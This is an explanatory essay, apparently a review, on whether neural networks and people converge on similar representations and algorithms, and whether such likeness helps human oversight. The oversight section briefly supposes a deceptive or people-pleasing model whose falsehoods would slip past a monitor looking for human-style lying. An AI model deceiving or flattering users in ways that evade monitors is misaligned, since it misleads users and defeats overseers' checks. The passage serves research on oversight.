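# Do neural networks converge on human-like internal algorithms, and does it help oversight?

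## What it means for a network and a person to use the same algorithm

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. During training, the network makes predictions, and an automatic procedure measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce it. Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, learn in this way to predict the next piece of a text, and this training also gives them abilities that nobody programmed, such as arithmetic. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to work out how trained networks do such things, and some of what they find resembles findings about human minds and brains. This raises the scientific question of whether networks and people solve the same problems by the same steps, and the practical question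 of whether people can more easily check and correct a machine that works as they do.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The lists then pass through a series of layers, several dozen in a large model. In each layer, an attention step copies information from the lists of earlier tokens into the current token's list, so the list for "it" can include information about an earlier phrase such as "the parcel". A second step transforms each list separately. Both steps add their results to the token's existing list. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it to the text and repeats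 the process. The numbers in the lists at a given layer are called the model's activations at that layer.

Anyone who has a network's weights can read every activation. Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, points out that networks are completely transparent in this sense, and that people who still feel they don't understand them must want another kind of knowledge. Interpretability researchers want to find representations, which are patterns of activity that track something, such as a number or a place, and that later computation can use. A single neuron, which is one number in the list of activations, is a poor candidate because networks spread one property over many neurons and load several properties onto one neuron, as Davies and Khakzar (2024) explain in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. Researchers therefore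 look for features, which are directions or components of the activations that respond to one identifiable property.

A sparse autoencoder finds features without a list of them drawn up beforehand. It is an auxiliary network that learns to rebuild each list of activations x as a weighted sum of fixed directions,

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where b is a constant, the d's are the directions and n is usually far larger than the length of x. Training pushes most of the f's to zero, so only a few are active for any one input. A researcher then collects the passages that make a particular f large, looks for what they have in common and writes a label. The decomposition is mechanical. The label is somebody's reading of it.

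A probe tests for a property the researcher has chosen in advance. In an example from Davies and Khakzar, a simple classifier receives the activations for each word of a sentence and learns to predict the word's part of speech. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but the network may never use it, and a powerful enough probe can learn the task by itself. Their extreme case is a captioning system that attaches a language model to a fixed image network. The language model is formally a probe of the image network, but the ability to write captions comes from the language model.

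Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing an activation and observing the effect on the output. Suppose a probe finds a component that encodes the last digit of the answer while a model works on 36 + 59. A researcher can overwrite that component with the value it takes for sums ending in 2. If the model now answers 92 instead of 95, it was relying on that component. If the answer doesn't change, the information was either unused or duplicated elsewhere.

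### Answers, representations and steps

David Marr, a neuroscientist who worked on vision, separated three levels of explaining any system that processes information: what it computes, what representations and steps it uses, and what it is physically made of. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates these levels with a supermarket cash register. The register computes sums. Its steps depend on how it encodes numbers. With decimal digits, it can add the rightmost column first and carry to the next, but with Roman numerals it would need a different routine. Its physical parts may be gears or silicon.

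Marr's middle level, which covers representations and algorithms, is the hard one to describe for a trained network. Davies and Khakzar observe that without some interpretation of the activations, Marr's scheme applies only trivially, with lists of numbers as the representations and running all the layers as the algorithm. That description fits every transformer on every task, so it cannot distinguish one way of adding from another.

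Cognitive science faced the same problem with computer models of the mind. Pylyshyn (1984), in *Computation and Cognition*, calls two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also reach those outputs by the same algorithm, built from the same elementary operations. Dawson (2022), in *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, illustrates the difference with ELIZA, a 1960s program that fitted users' sentences into templates and replied like a therapist. Some users refused to believe that ELIZA was not human, although it had almost no machinery for understanding a sentence.

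Saying that a network and a person follow the same steps means little until someone decides what counts as one step. Pylyshyn takes up a warning from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who pioneered the computer simulation of human problem-solving. If the steps are too large, a single step contains the processing that needs explaining. If they are too small, their order looks arbitrary, because a higher-level plan determines it. For addition, "the network adds" is too coarse a description, and a log of several billion multiplications is too fine. Any useful comparison with people needs a level of detail between these, such as "it carries the one".

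A network and a person can be alike in three ways. They share behaviour if they give the same answers, ideally down to the same mistakes. They share a representation if their internal activity tracks the same things and arranges them alike, which researchers often measure by checking whether both treat the same pairs of items as near or far apart. They share an algorithm if they follow the same sequence of steps from representation to answer. A network might encode numbers much as people do and still combine them by a procedure no person uses. Two systems can also share an algorithm but use different representations. A binary adding machine and a clerk with a pencil both add column by column and carry, though the machine works on binary digits and the clerk on decimal ones.

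Evidence for one kind of likeness is often used to claim another. Researchers who probed successive layers of BERT, an early language model, could detect surface properties of a text in the earliest layers, grammar in later ones, and meaning later still. Davies and Khakzar cite this as the basis of an influential argument that BERT processes language in the same order as a traditional language-processing program. But the probes only located information, and the order of processing was an inference from those locations.

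### Counting and recall

A six-year-old and an adult both say that 3 + 5 is 8. The child may start at five and count "six, seven, eight", while the adult may simply remember. On this one sum nobody can tell them apart by the answer, but over many sums the two algorithms predict different response times. For someone who counts up from the larger number, the time to add m and n should be

T = a + b × min(m, n)

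where min(m, n) is the smaller of the two numbers, b is the time for one count, and a covers reading the problem and saying the answer. Counting makes 3 + 5 slower than 2 + 6, although the answer is the same. Pure recall gives b a value near zero.

Guy Groen and John Parkman ran this test in 1972, as Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013) recount in *On the problem-size effect in small additions*. First-graders took about 410 milliseconds longer for each extra unit in the smaller number, a plausible pace for counting. Adults took only 20 milliseconds longer, which Groen and Parkman judged too fast for counting. They proposed that adults recall the answer on most trials and fall back on counting in about 5 per cent of them, which fits the data because 5 per cent of 410 is roughly 20. Even this textbook case is still disputed. Barrouillet and Thevenot timed 91 adults on very small sums and argue that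 adults move quickly along a mental number line, but defenders of recall reject this interpretation.

Pylyshyn argues that absolute speed reveals little about an algorithm because it depends on the machine, and that how the number of steps grows as the problem changes is more informative. A computer that fetches a stored item by name needs about the same number of steps however long the table is. When a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads symbols along a tape, emulates the same lookup, the number of steps grows with the square of the number of items. Two systems whose step counts grow differently cannot be running the same algorithm, though matching growth doesn't prove that they are.

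Pylyshyn also warns that response times are evidence about steps only if we assume that more steps take more time. Response times sometimes reflect what people know about the task instead. For example, someone asked to scan a mental picture may take longer over a longer distance because they know real scanning would. Psychologists therefore also look for evidence in errors and in intermediate states, which they try to observe by having people think aloud. Some researchers have reconstructed detailed procedures for subtraction from children's wrong answers alone.

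### What could stand in for response time in a network

A transformer runs all its layers for every token, so it does as much computation for a one-token answer to 3 + 5 as for 1 + 1, and timing it doesn't show which question is harder for it. In *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) use depth instead of time. They apply a model's final read-out to the activations at every earlier layer, which yields the answer the model would give if it stopped there. Their "time to decision" is the layer from which the right answer stays more probable than a tempting wrong one. A person asked for the capital of Illinois may think of Chicago before Springfield. On questions of this kind, the middle layers of OLMo-2 13B, a mid-sized model, gave the larger city the higher probability, and the later layers favoured the capital. The smallest model in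 the study favoured the wrong city at every layer, and the largest favoured the right one throughout. In many of the cases they tested, adding measures from across the layers to the model's final output improved predictions of human accuracy, response times and typing corrections.

*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) applies the same idea to vision, using a network that learns from several views of a scene. It reports that people needed about 31 milliseconds more for each additional layer the network needed. The correlation was 0.80 across trials grouped by layer. An analysis that controlled for the network's confidence left a small but statistically significant correlation of 0.16.

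Another substitute is the length of a model's reasoning. Reasoning models write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and the number of tokens varies from problem to problem. De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, found that this number predicts human response times. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that the average correlation in that study was 0.57 among problems of one type and 0.97 across seven types of task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) extends the finding to inference from evidence to explanation. For invented words, however, *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found a positive link for one model, o4-mini, but no general correspondence.

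Such correlations reveal rather little about algorithms, because harder problems take longer under almost any algorithm. The researchers mostly agree. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a study of content moderation, states that its results establish no connection at the algorithmic level, and Hu and Wang report that de Varda and colleagues defend their result as a similarity in how systems spend effort, not in mechanism. Groen and Parkman could distinguish counting from recall because the two predicted different slopes against one particular quantity, but a correlation between tokens and seconds alone doesn't test one algorithm's prediction against another's.

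Hu and Wang also ran a sharper test. People slow down when a sum in digits requires a carry, but show no reliable slowing when the same kind of sum is written in words. GPT-OSS-120B, the larger of the two open models they tested, wrote significantly more tokens for carries in digits, but the effect in words was weak. This rules out the model padding every answer alike. The model may carry as people do, or it may have learned from human text which sums call for more writing, which would parallel Pylyshyn's example of the mental picture.

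Researchers can inspect a network's intermediate states and alter them one at a time. Psychologists can't do this with people, so the human side of the comparison is weaker. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* argues that nobody can choose between rival computational accounts of thought without also studying the brain processes that carry out the computations.

### Which networks, and which people

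Convergence means that separately formed systems arrive at similar representations or algorithms. Much interpretability research assumes, as He and colleagues note, that features and the circuits connecting them recur across models. If so, what an auditor learns from one network carries over to others. But networks could all agree on a way of adding that no person has ever used, so convergence between models and people is a separate claim that needs evidence from people.

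People do not all solve the same problem in the same way. Adults in one study that Barrouillet and Thevenot cite reported recalling the answer on more than 80 per cent of small additions but on only 47 per cent of large ones, leaving aside doubles such as 7 + 7. Groen and Parkman explain their 20 milliseconds as an average of two algorithms, so it describes neither. A network could match that average closely without resembling any person. Hu and colleagues leave it open whether one pass through a large model is more like one person's thinking or like a whole population's. Because "the human algorithm" for a task is often a mixture, researchers need to specify which component they are comparing the network with for the test to be fair.

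### Oversight, and two claims to test

In oversight, people and tools they trust check what a model is doing and correct it. Before release, auditors test a model for dangerous abilities or hidden aims, sometimes by examining its activations as well as its answers. Once it is in use, monitors watch its outputs, written reasoning or internal activity for signs of trouble. If auditors or monitors find a fault, developers try to remove it by further training.

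Deception shows why it matters which algorithm a model uses. He et al. ask how a deceptive model represents the true state of the world, how it represents an intention to deceive, and how the two combine to produce the output. People commonly lie by knowing the truth and intending to say something else, so a monitor could look for that combination in a model. If training instead left a model with a habit of telling users whatever pleases them, without representing the truth at any step, users would hear the same falsehoods but the monitor would not flag them.

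The first claim to test is that networks converge on human algorithms, meaning that training leads them to carry out tasks by steps people also use, without being taught those steps. The second is that this likeness helps oversight. Neither guarantees the other. A network that resembles people in most respects may invite false familiarity, in which people wrongly think they understand its internal process because they can describe it in human terms. Thompson quotes the philosopher Carl Craver's more general warning that "the pleasure of understanding is often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding." Conversely, a human-readable feature may be useful to an auditor even where the surrounding steps are unlike human ones.

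## Theoretical reasons to expect convergence and to doubt it

Neural networks and people might converge on similar algorithms because they deal with the same world. If that world has a structure that any good predictor must capture, systems that form separately may capture it in similar ways. But many different algorithms can usually compute the same function, so two systems need not settle on the same one.

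### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks with different designs, training data and goals are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on its wall. Photographs and captions correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks recover a model of the reality that produced them.

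Their mathematical argument describes an idealised world in which every event has exactly one matching image and one matching caption. A network that sees only images learns to tell pairs that occur close together in time from pairs picked at random. If it learns perfectly, the similarity between its activations for images a and b equals, up to a constant,

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

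where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur near each other, and P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of each alone. This quantity, called pointwise mutual information, is high for pairs such as thunder and lightning that turn up together more often than chance. Captions match events one to one as well, so they have the same probabilities, and a network that sees only captions arrives at the same similarities.

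The one-to-one assumption does not hold for real data. Huh and colleagues themselves ask what image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that representations of two kinds of data can converge only to the extent that the data carry the same information.

Researchers have proposed three pressures that could make real networks converge. Every task a network must perform rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that performs many tasks. A larger network can express more functions, so if a best representation exists, the larger network is more likely to reach it. Training also favours simple solutions, more strongly in larger networks, which should keep a network with billions of weights from settling on a needlessly complicated one.

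Each pressure leads to convergence only under a further assumption. Even if tasks reduce the number of possible solutions, many may remain, especially since tasks constrain a network's outputs and different internal arrangements can produce the same outputs. The argument from size holds only if a single best representation exists and is the same for different training goals. The argument from simplicity holds only if the same solutions are simple for every system, but what counts as simple depends on which operations a system performs easily.

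Critics also question what the networks are converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different networks' representations line up, but objects that Huh and colleagues' target, a probability distribution over events, isn't a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from the philosophy of mind. In a standard example, a pattern of activity appears for horses and also for cows on a dark night. Correlation alone can't settle whether the pattern represents horses or horses-or-dimly-seen-cows, and neither can finding the same pattern in a second network. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) disputes the measurements, challenging how much of the apparent convergence is genuine.

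Even a firm result would mostly concern convergence between models. As van Bree (2024) notes in *When neural network representations converge*, Huh and colleagues test only whether networks resemble each other. They expect brains to converge too, because brains also have to extract structure from images, text and sounds. But they warn that developers often try to imitate human reasoning, so some of the likeness may come from the developers' choices.

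### Natural abstractions

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, uses physics to argue for convergence. A gear contains a huge number of moving atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox takes only one number, the gear's angle. When balls bounce in a closed box, small uncertainties grow until nobody can predict the balls' positions, and only a few conserved quantities, such as total energy, remain informative. Wentworth calls such short summaries abstractions.

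His hypothesis combines three claims: that for most physical systems, a short summary captures whatever about the system matters far away, that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought, and that a wide range of minds and machines learn roughly the same concepts. If all three hold, an AI system would have concepts such as "tree" and "person" much as people do, and developers could use those concepts to specify what people value.

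Ordinary science supports the first claim. In Wentworth's example, an experimenter can get a consistent speed from a sled by controlling about a dozen variables out of billions. The other two claims don't follow from it. A mechanic who wants to know when the gear will break needs to know about its cracks as well as its angle, so the right summary depends on the purpose, and systems with different senses or goals may need different summaries. A commenter on Wentworth's post similarly distinguishes useful abstractions from unique ones, and cites competing schools within a science as evidence that one phenomenon can have several good descriptions. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of the research programme, separates the general hypothesis from Wentworth's mathematical account of what an abstraction is, which could fail even if the hypothesis is true.

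### Learning from human text

A more specific reason to expect language models to resemble people is that they learn largely from human writing. This text contains people's categories, mistakes and sometimes their working, such as a sum with its carries written out, and it can shape a model's representations as well as its answers. Huh and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that the distances between colours in language models' representations closely mirror those in human perception.

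The argument supports human-like output more directly than human-like processing. Training corrects only errors in prediction, so if two models make the same predictions by different internal steps, the text itself does not favour the more human-like one. Most text also leaves out the steps behind it, such as whether the writer of "3 + 5 = 8" counted or remembered. Written-out working is a partial exception, because a model can learn to write the same steps in its chain of thought. Even then, the computation that produces each token may be quite unlike a person's.

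### Different limits, and fitting without rules

Limits on memory, time and energy affect which algorithm is practical. People can hold only a few items in mind at once, so it makes sense for them to add numbers one column at a time and write down the carry. A transformer has less need to go column by column, because its attention can copy from any earlier token within its range and each layer can work on many partial results in parallel. But it has a fixed number of layers per token, while a person can keep working on a problem. Brains also have to limit their energy use, which may shape how they represent quantities (an idea called efficient coding), whereas ordinary training does not directly penalise a network for the energy its activity uses.

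Networks and people also learn from different data. FaceNet, a face-recognition network, learned from 200 million images of 8 million people (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020, *Direct-fit to nature*), whereas a person knows roughly 5,000 faces.

Hasson and colleagues argue that a system trained on data this dense can do well without learning any explicit rule. They trained a small network, with about 180,600 weights, to predict points on a sine wave, a regular curve that one short formula describes. All 10,000 training points lay between −5 and 5 on the horizontal axis. The network predicted new points in that range about as well as the formula did, but failed outside it. It had learned to interpolate, or place new cases among familiar ones, but not the rule that continues the wave. When they retrained the network on an irregular curve with no simple formula, over a wider range, it predicted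 new points within that range too.

Hasson and colleagues call this process direct fit. It counts against the idea that good performance requires human-like rules, but networks could still resemble brains, which they argue are direct-fit systems too. In their view, the simple principles that psychologists find in the brain often reflect the simplicity of their experiments. If so, a network and a person might recognise faces by similar interpolation, and neither process would have a short description in words. The argument is less convincing for long addition, which people do by following rules they can state.

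### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition, or adding around a clock face, is simple enough for researchers to compare whole algorithms. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on a clock with 59 hours. Many of the networks placed the numbers on circles, a representation known as a Fourier feature, with number a at the point

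(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59

and the whole number k sets the spacing. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) offers a reason for the shape. If a network learns that order and grouping don't matter in modular addition, its representations should form a closed loop. The task therefore goes some way towards fixing the representation. It leaves the algorithm more open.

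In the clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, the network adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 sits at 300 degrees and 3 at 90, and their total of 390 is a full turn plus 30 degrees, the position of 1. Doing this with coordinates requires multiplication, as in

cos w(a + b) = cos wa × cos wb − sin wa × sin wb

and a transformer's attention can supply it.

In the pizza algorithm, the network takes the midpoint between the two positions. The midpoint of 10 and 3 lies on a line through the centre at 15 degrees. The midpoints of 11 and 2, and of 5 and 8, lie on the same line, and those pairs also add up to 1. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by finding the line. This takes only averages and absolute values, which the other layers compute easily. The method breaks down for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and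 8, because their midpoints all fall at the centre. The two algorithms therefore give a candidate answer c different scores:

clock: cos w(a + b − c)

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor in the pizza score shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite points. Networks make up for this by combining several circles with different spacings.

Zhong and colleagues found the pizza pattern in a network whose attention they had held constant. After they isolated a single circle, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula 75 per cent. Networks with stronger attention tended to learn the clock and those with wider layers the pizza, with a sharp boundary between the two, although both algorithms gave perfect accuracy. Only 34 per cent of their one-layer transformers had circular representations. These results weaken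 the argument from simplicity, because the algorithm a network learned depended on which operations its design made easy, and those may be different in a brain.

Two later papers by an overlapping group of researchers dispute the contrast. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. In this algorithm, each group of neurons narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the network selects the number common to all the sets. Similarly, a number below 91 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13 must be 10.

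Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reanalysed two of Zhong and colleagues' saved networks, one of each supposed kind, and found the same pizza-like disc in both. After training hundreds more, they concluded that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. The two groups disagree partly because Zhong and colleagues relied mainly on output scores and how sensitive those scores were to the inputs, while the reanalysis relied on groups of neurons. They also disagree about how large a step to count, the problem Pylyshyn raised for human thought. Even if the later papers are right, they show convergence between models and give no evidence about people.

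### Good output from disordered internals

Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that a network can produce the right output from badly organised representations. Their main example comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly picking favourites from 15 variants. A small network generated each picture by turning the position of every pixel into a colour, and the site mutated the networks of the pictures that visitors picked. One line of breeding led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to copy the skull in the usual way, and its picture looks identical to the original.

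Because the only inputs are positions, researchers can display the activity of every neuron as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early, and separate neurons correspond to parts such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained copy, no symmetry appears before the final layer, and changing a weight distorts the whole skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained copy's representation "fractured" and "entangled" because it splits one concept into disconnected pieces and lets unrelated concepts interfere with each other.

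They loosely compare the bred network to a human brain, and the copy to a language model that learns to reproduce what people write. On that comparison, the experiment is a small test of the argument from human text, and the copy reproduced every output of the bred network but not its internal organisation. They see signs of the same fault in the 2020 language model GPT-3. It correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three trials, but each time it added three chickens, two ducks and four geese, it answered ten instead of nine.

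A network that draws one skull lacks the pressure from many tasks that Huh and colleagues describe, so fracture might fade with scale. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence from large models as mixed. Other researchers have found orderly curves in language models for counting and the days of the week, but GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3 per cent less well after prompt changes that preserved the meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that representations become orderly for topics with plentiful training data but stay fractured for topics with little.

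They also trained networks alongside a second network that penalised irregular activations. The internal patterns became more regular, and a transformer learning modular division needed a median of 8,000 steps to generalise instead of 98,000. Standard training methods therefore don't inevitably produce disorder, but low error alone doesn't prevent it. A disordered network also isn't necessarily unlike a person, because human representations might be fractured too.

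### What experiments could check

| Argument | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Platonic representation | Representations grow more alike as models become larger and perform more tasks | Likeness stalls or falls as models improve |
| Natural abstractions | Different designs trained in one simulated world learn the same short summaries, and people recognise them | Networks predict equally well from different summaries |
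| Human text | Models match people's answers more closely than their unwritten steps | Models match both equally well |
| Direct fit | Accuracy collapses outside the range of the training data | Networks apply a rule far beyond that range |
| Fractured representations | Altering how a model counts bricks leaves its counting of apples unchanged | One alteration changes all counting alike |

Some of these predictions extend to people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if scale and performance push models towards an ideal representation that brains share, each should also make models more like brains. Hasson and colleagues predict that FaceNet would perform more like a person if it were trained on a few million images of only 5,000 faces.

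The Platonic and natural-abstraction predictions concern representations, so confirming them would not show which algorithm a network uses. To test for a shared algorithm, researchers need a task on which different algorithms produce measurably different results, as counting and recall do in response times. In modular addition, the pizza algorithm produces weak scores when the two numbers being added are on opposite sides of the circle.

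## Measured similarity between models, brains and human judgements

Researchers test whether representations converge by giving two systems the same items and comparing how each system represents them in relation to one another. They can't compare two networks' activations number by number, because the two lists may differ in length and the tenth number in one doesn't correspond to the tenth in the other. Brain recordings are also in different units from network activations.

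### Three measures

Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, compares the distances between items in one system with the distances between the same items in another. For example, a person might rate how different a dog, a wolf and a car are on a scale from 0 to 10, and a researcher could compare those ratings with the distances between a network's activations for pictures of the three.

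| Pair | Person's rating | Network's distance |
|---|---|---|
| dog and wolf | 2 | 0.1 |
| dog and car | 9 | 0.7 |
| wolf and car | 8 | 0.9 |

The researcher then correlates the two columns. The difference in units doesn't matter, because a correlation only measures whether pairs with high values in one column also have high values in the other. An ordinary correlation gives 0.93, since both systems put the dog near the wolf and the car far from both. A rank correlation, which uses only the order of the pairs, gives 0.5, because the person puts the dog farthest from the car and the network puts the wolf farthest. The same data can therefore produce very different scores, depending on the measure.

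Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores distances and checks only which items are close. For each of n items, the researcher lists the k nearest others in each system and calculates what share of the two lists is the same:

overlap = average over all items of (number of shared neighbours ÷ k)

With k = 1, the dog and the wolf are each other's nearest neighbour in both columns. The car's nearest neighbour is the wolf for the person and the dog for the network, so the overlap is 2/3. Unrelated systems would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 1/2 with three items but close to zero with a thousand.

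Studies comparing networks with brains often use linear prediction. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records activity in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. For each voxel, researchers fit a weighted sum of the network's activations to the voxel's responses to some of the images, then test it on the remaining images. A high score is easier to get this way than by comparing distances, because the fit can ignore activations that don't help. Recordings are noisy, so researchers often report results as a share of the noise ceiling, the best score a perfect model could achieve on such data.

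### Agreement between models

The main measurements behind the Platonic hypothesis use neighbour overlap. Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on photographs of places and found that models that performed well on more visual tasks were more similar to one another. They then gave Wikipedia images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the images. More detailed captions increased the overlap, as the paper's argument about shared information predicts.

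The highest score between language and vision, however, was 0.16 out of a possible 1. On average, the two models shared fewer than two of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Chance agreement on about a thousand items is roughly 0.01, so the similarity is real but small. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić) shows that large models can score higher on similarity measures for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. Wider models have longer lists of activations, which produce more chance agreement on many measures when the number of items is fixed. Deeper models have more layers to compare, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers that could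 match by chance, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

Their correction shuffles the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, then repeats the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they find the score τ that only about 5 per cent of them exceed, and treat it as zero:

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

where s is the original score. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One of their global measures, centred kernel alignment, resembles representational similarity analysis in using the similarities among all the items. Before correction, its scores had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability, and afterwards 0.45. For neighbour overlap the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are near each other, but find little evidence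 that they converge on the overall geometry. Even among near neighbours, the models did not agree on the distances.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison changes two things at once, because neighbour overlap both looks only at nearby items and ignores distances. To separate the two, they joined all the items in each model with the shortest possible set of links and counted the links that both models shared. In the example above, the person's links would be dog–wolf and wolf–car, and the network's dog–wolf and dog–car, so they share one of two. This measure spans the whole collection but still ignores distances. On 204 vision-language pairs, it generally rose with model size and closely tracked neighbour overlap (rank correlation 0.968).

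A further test gave shared links less weight the more their relative lengths differed. Under a moderate rule, which cuts a link's weight to about 0.39 if its length differs by 10 per cent, the new measure kept 35 per cent of its original value and neighbour overlap kept 39 per cent. Under a rule ten times stricter, both kept less than 6 per cent. A stricter rule is bound to lower the scores, but the increase with model size also flattened. So as models get larger, they become more similar in which things they place together, over long ranges as well as short ones, but much less so in how far apart they place them. The mathematical argument for the Platonic hypothesis implies that the distances will match too, so the measured convergence is weaker than the argument implies.

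### Networks and the visual cortex

The results above concern only models. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, tested whether the parts of a network that other networks share are also shared by brains. They split the activations of many vision networks into more than 200,000 dimensions, or independent directions of variation, and scored each dimension for universality and brain similarity. Universality was how well the activations of other networks predicted the dimension, and brain similarity was how well fMRI recordings from eight people predicted it, using 872 photographs that all eight had seen.

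The two scores were positively correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.61 among 20 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, 0.65 among 19 networks with different designs, and 0.68 among nine networks trained on different tasks. Part of this correlation arises because dimensions that account for more of a network's activity tend to be more universal. Controlling for that lowered the correlations to between 0.29 and 0.40. Untrained networks also had dimensions in common because they processed the same photographs, but these matched the brain much less well, so learning contributes to the match beyond what the images alone produce. In a late layer, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped pictures by meaning, such as food, sports and animals, while the 100 least universal did not.

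Most dimensions, however, were found in only one network and were absent from the brain recordings. When Chen and Bonner kept only the ten, or even the five, most universal dimensions of each network, its score on representational similarity analysis stayed about the same or rose slightly. That supports convergence on a small core, but it also means that we may learn almost nothing about the rest of the network from a high score. The main comparisons included only networks trained on natural photographs, so the core may be specific to them.

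*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports that dimensions shared across vision models are easier for people to interpret than model-specific ones, and that the shared dimensions predict human similarity judgements and the activity of neurons in macaques.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, found that models that did better on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the objects in photographs, resembled both the brain and each other more closely. They used linear prediction on recordings from the same fMRI collection that Chen and Bonner used. In some higher visual areas, including one that responds to bodies, the typical model reached about 60 per cent of the noise ceiling.

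Their proposed explanation is that good models have a low local intrinsic dimension, a measure of how many independent directions an item's near neighbours spread out in. Doubling the search distance doubles the number of neighbours for points along a line and quadruples it for points on a flat surface. Models with a lower dimension performed better, agreed more with other models and matched the brain more closely. These are correlations, so low dimension could be a by-product of good training rather than the cause of the similarity. The two studies also share a source of brain data, so Yu and colleagues' result is not an independent replication of Chen and Bonner's.

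Other evidence points the opposite way. *Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) compared 14 networks with human fMRI data. Some networks fully captured the brain's lower-level representations of real objects, but none fully captured the higher-level ones. For artificial objects, no network fully captured the representations at either level.

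*Can deep neural networks learn biological vision?*, a review by Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), argues that the newest vision models are worse models of primate vision than earlier ones. Its evidence is recordings of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, which supports object recognition. More accurate networks predicted these neurons' responses better up to about 70 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, and the best explained roughly half of the variation. Above that level of accuracy, more accurate networks predicted the responses worse. In a larger set of models, EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperforms people at naming objects, matched the neurons only as well as a small 2019 network.

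Linsley and colleagues also compared which parts of a picture people and networks rely on. People marked the regions they thought identified an object, and the researchers mapped how much each pixel affected a network's decision. The best network's maps captured about half of the variation in the human ones. More accurate networks matched people less and made more use of cues such as background texture. Yet the review also reports that networks' mistakes have come to resemble human mistakes as accuracy has risen, so networks can behave more like people while relying on less human-like features.

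Differences in measurement may partly explain the conflict with Yu and colleagues. A voxel averages over a very large number of neurons, so a network could predict voxels well without matching individual neurons. A positive correlation across weak and strong models could also hide a decline among the strongest. Testing the same models on both kinds of recording would show how much of the disagreement remains. Until then, it is uncertain whether vision models automatically become more brain-like as they improve. Linsley and colleagues improved the match by training networks to rely on the regions people mark, which suggests that the divergence comes from how developers train networks and is not inevitable.

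### Judgements about objects

Psychologists can also study representations through the choices people make. In the odd-one-out task, a person sees three objects and picks the one least like the others. A public dataset contains 4.7 million such answers covering 1,854 everyday objects. An algorithm uses these answers to score every object on several dozen dimensions, such as "food-related" or "round", and adjusts the scores until they predict which object people pick.

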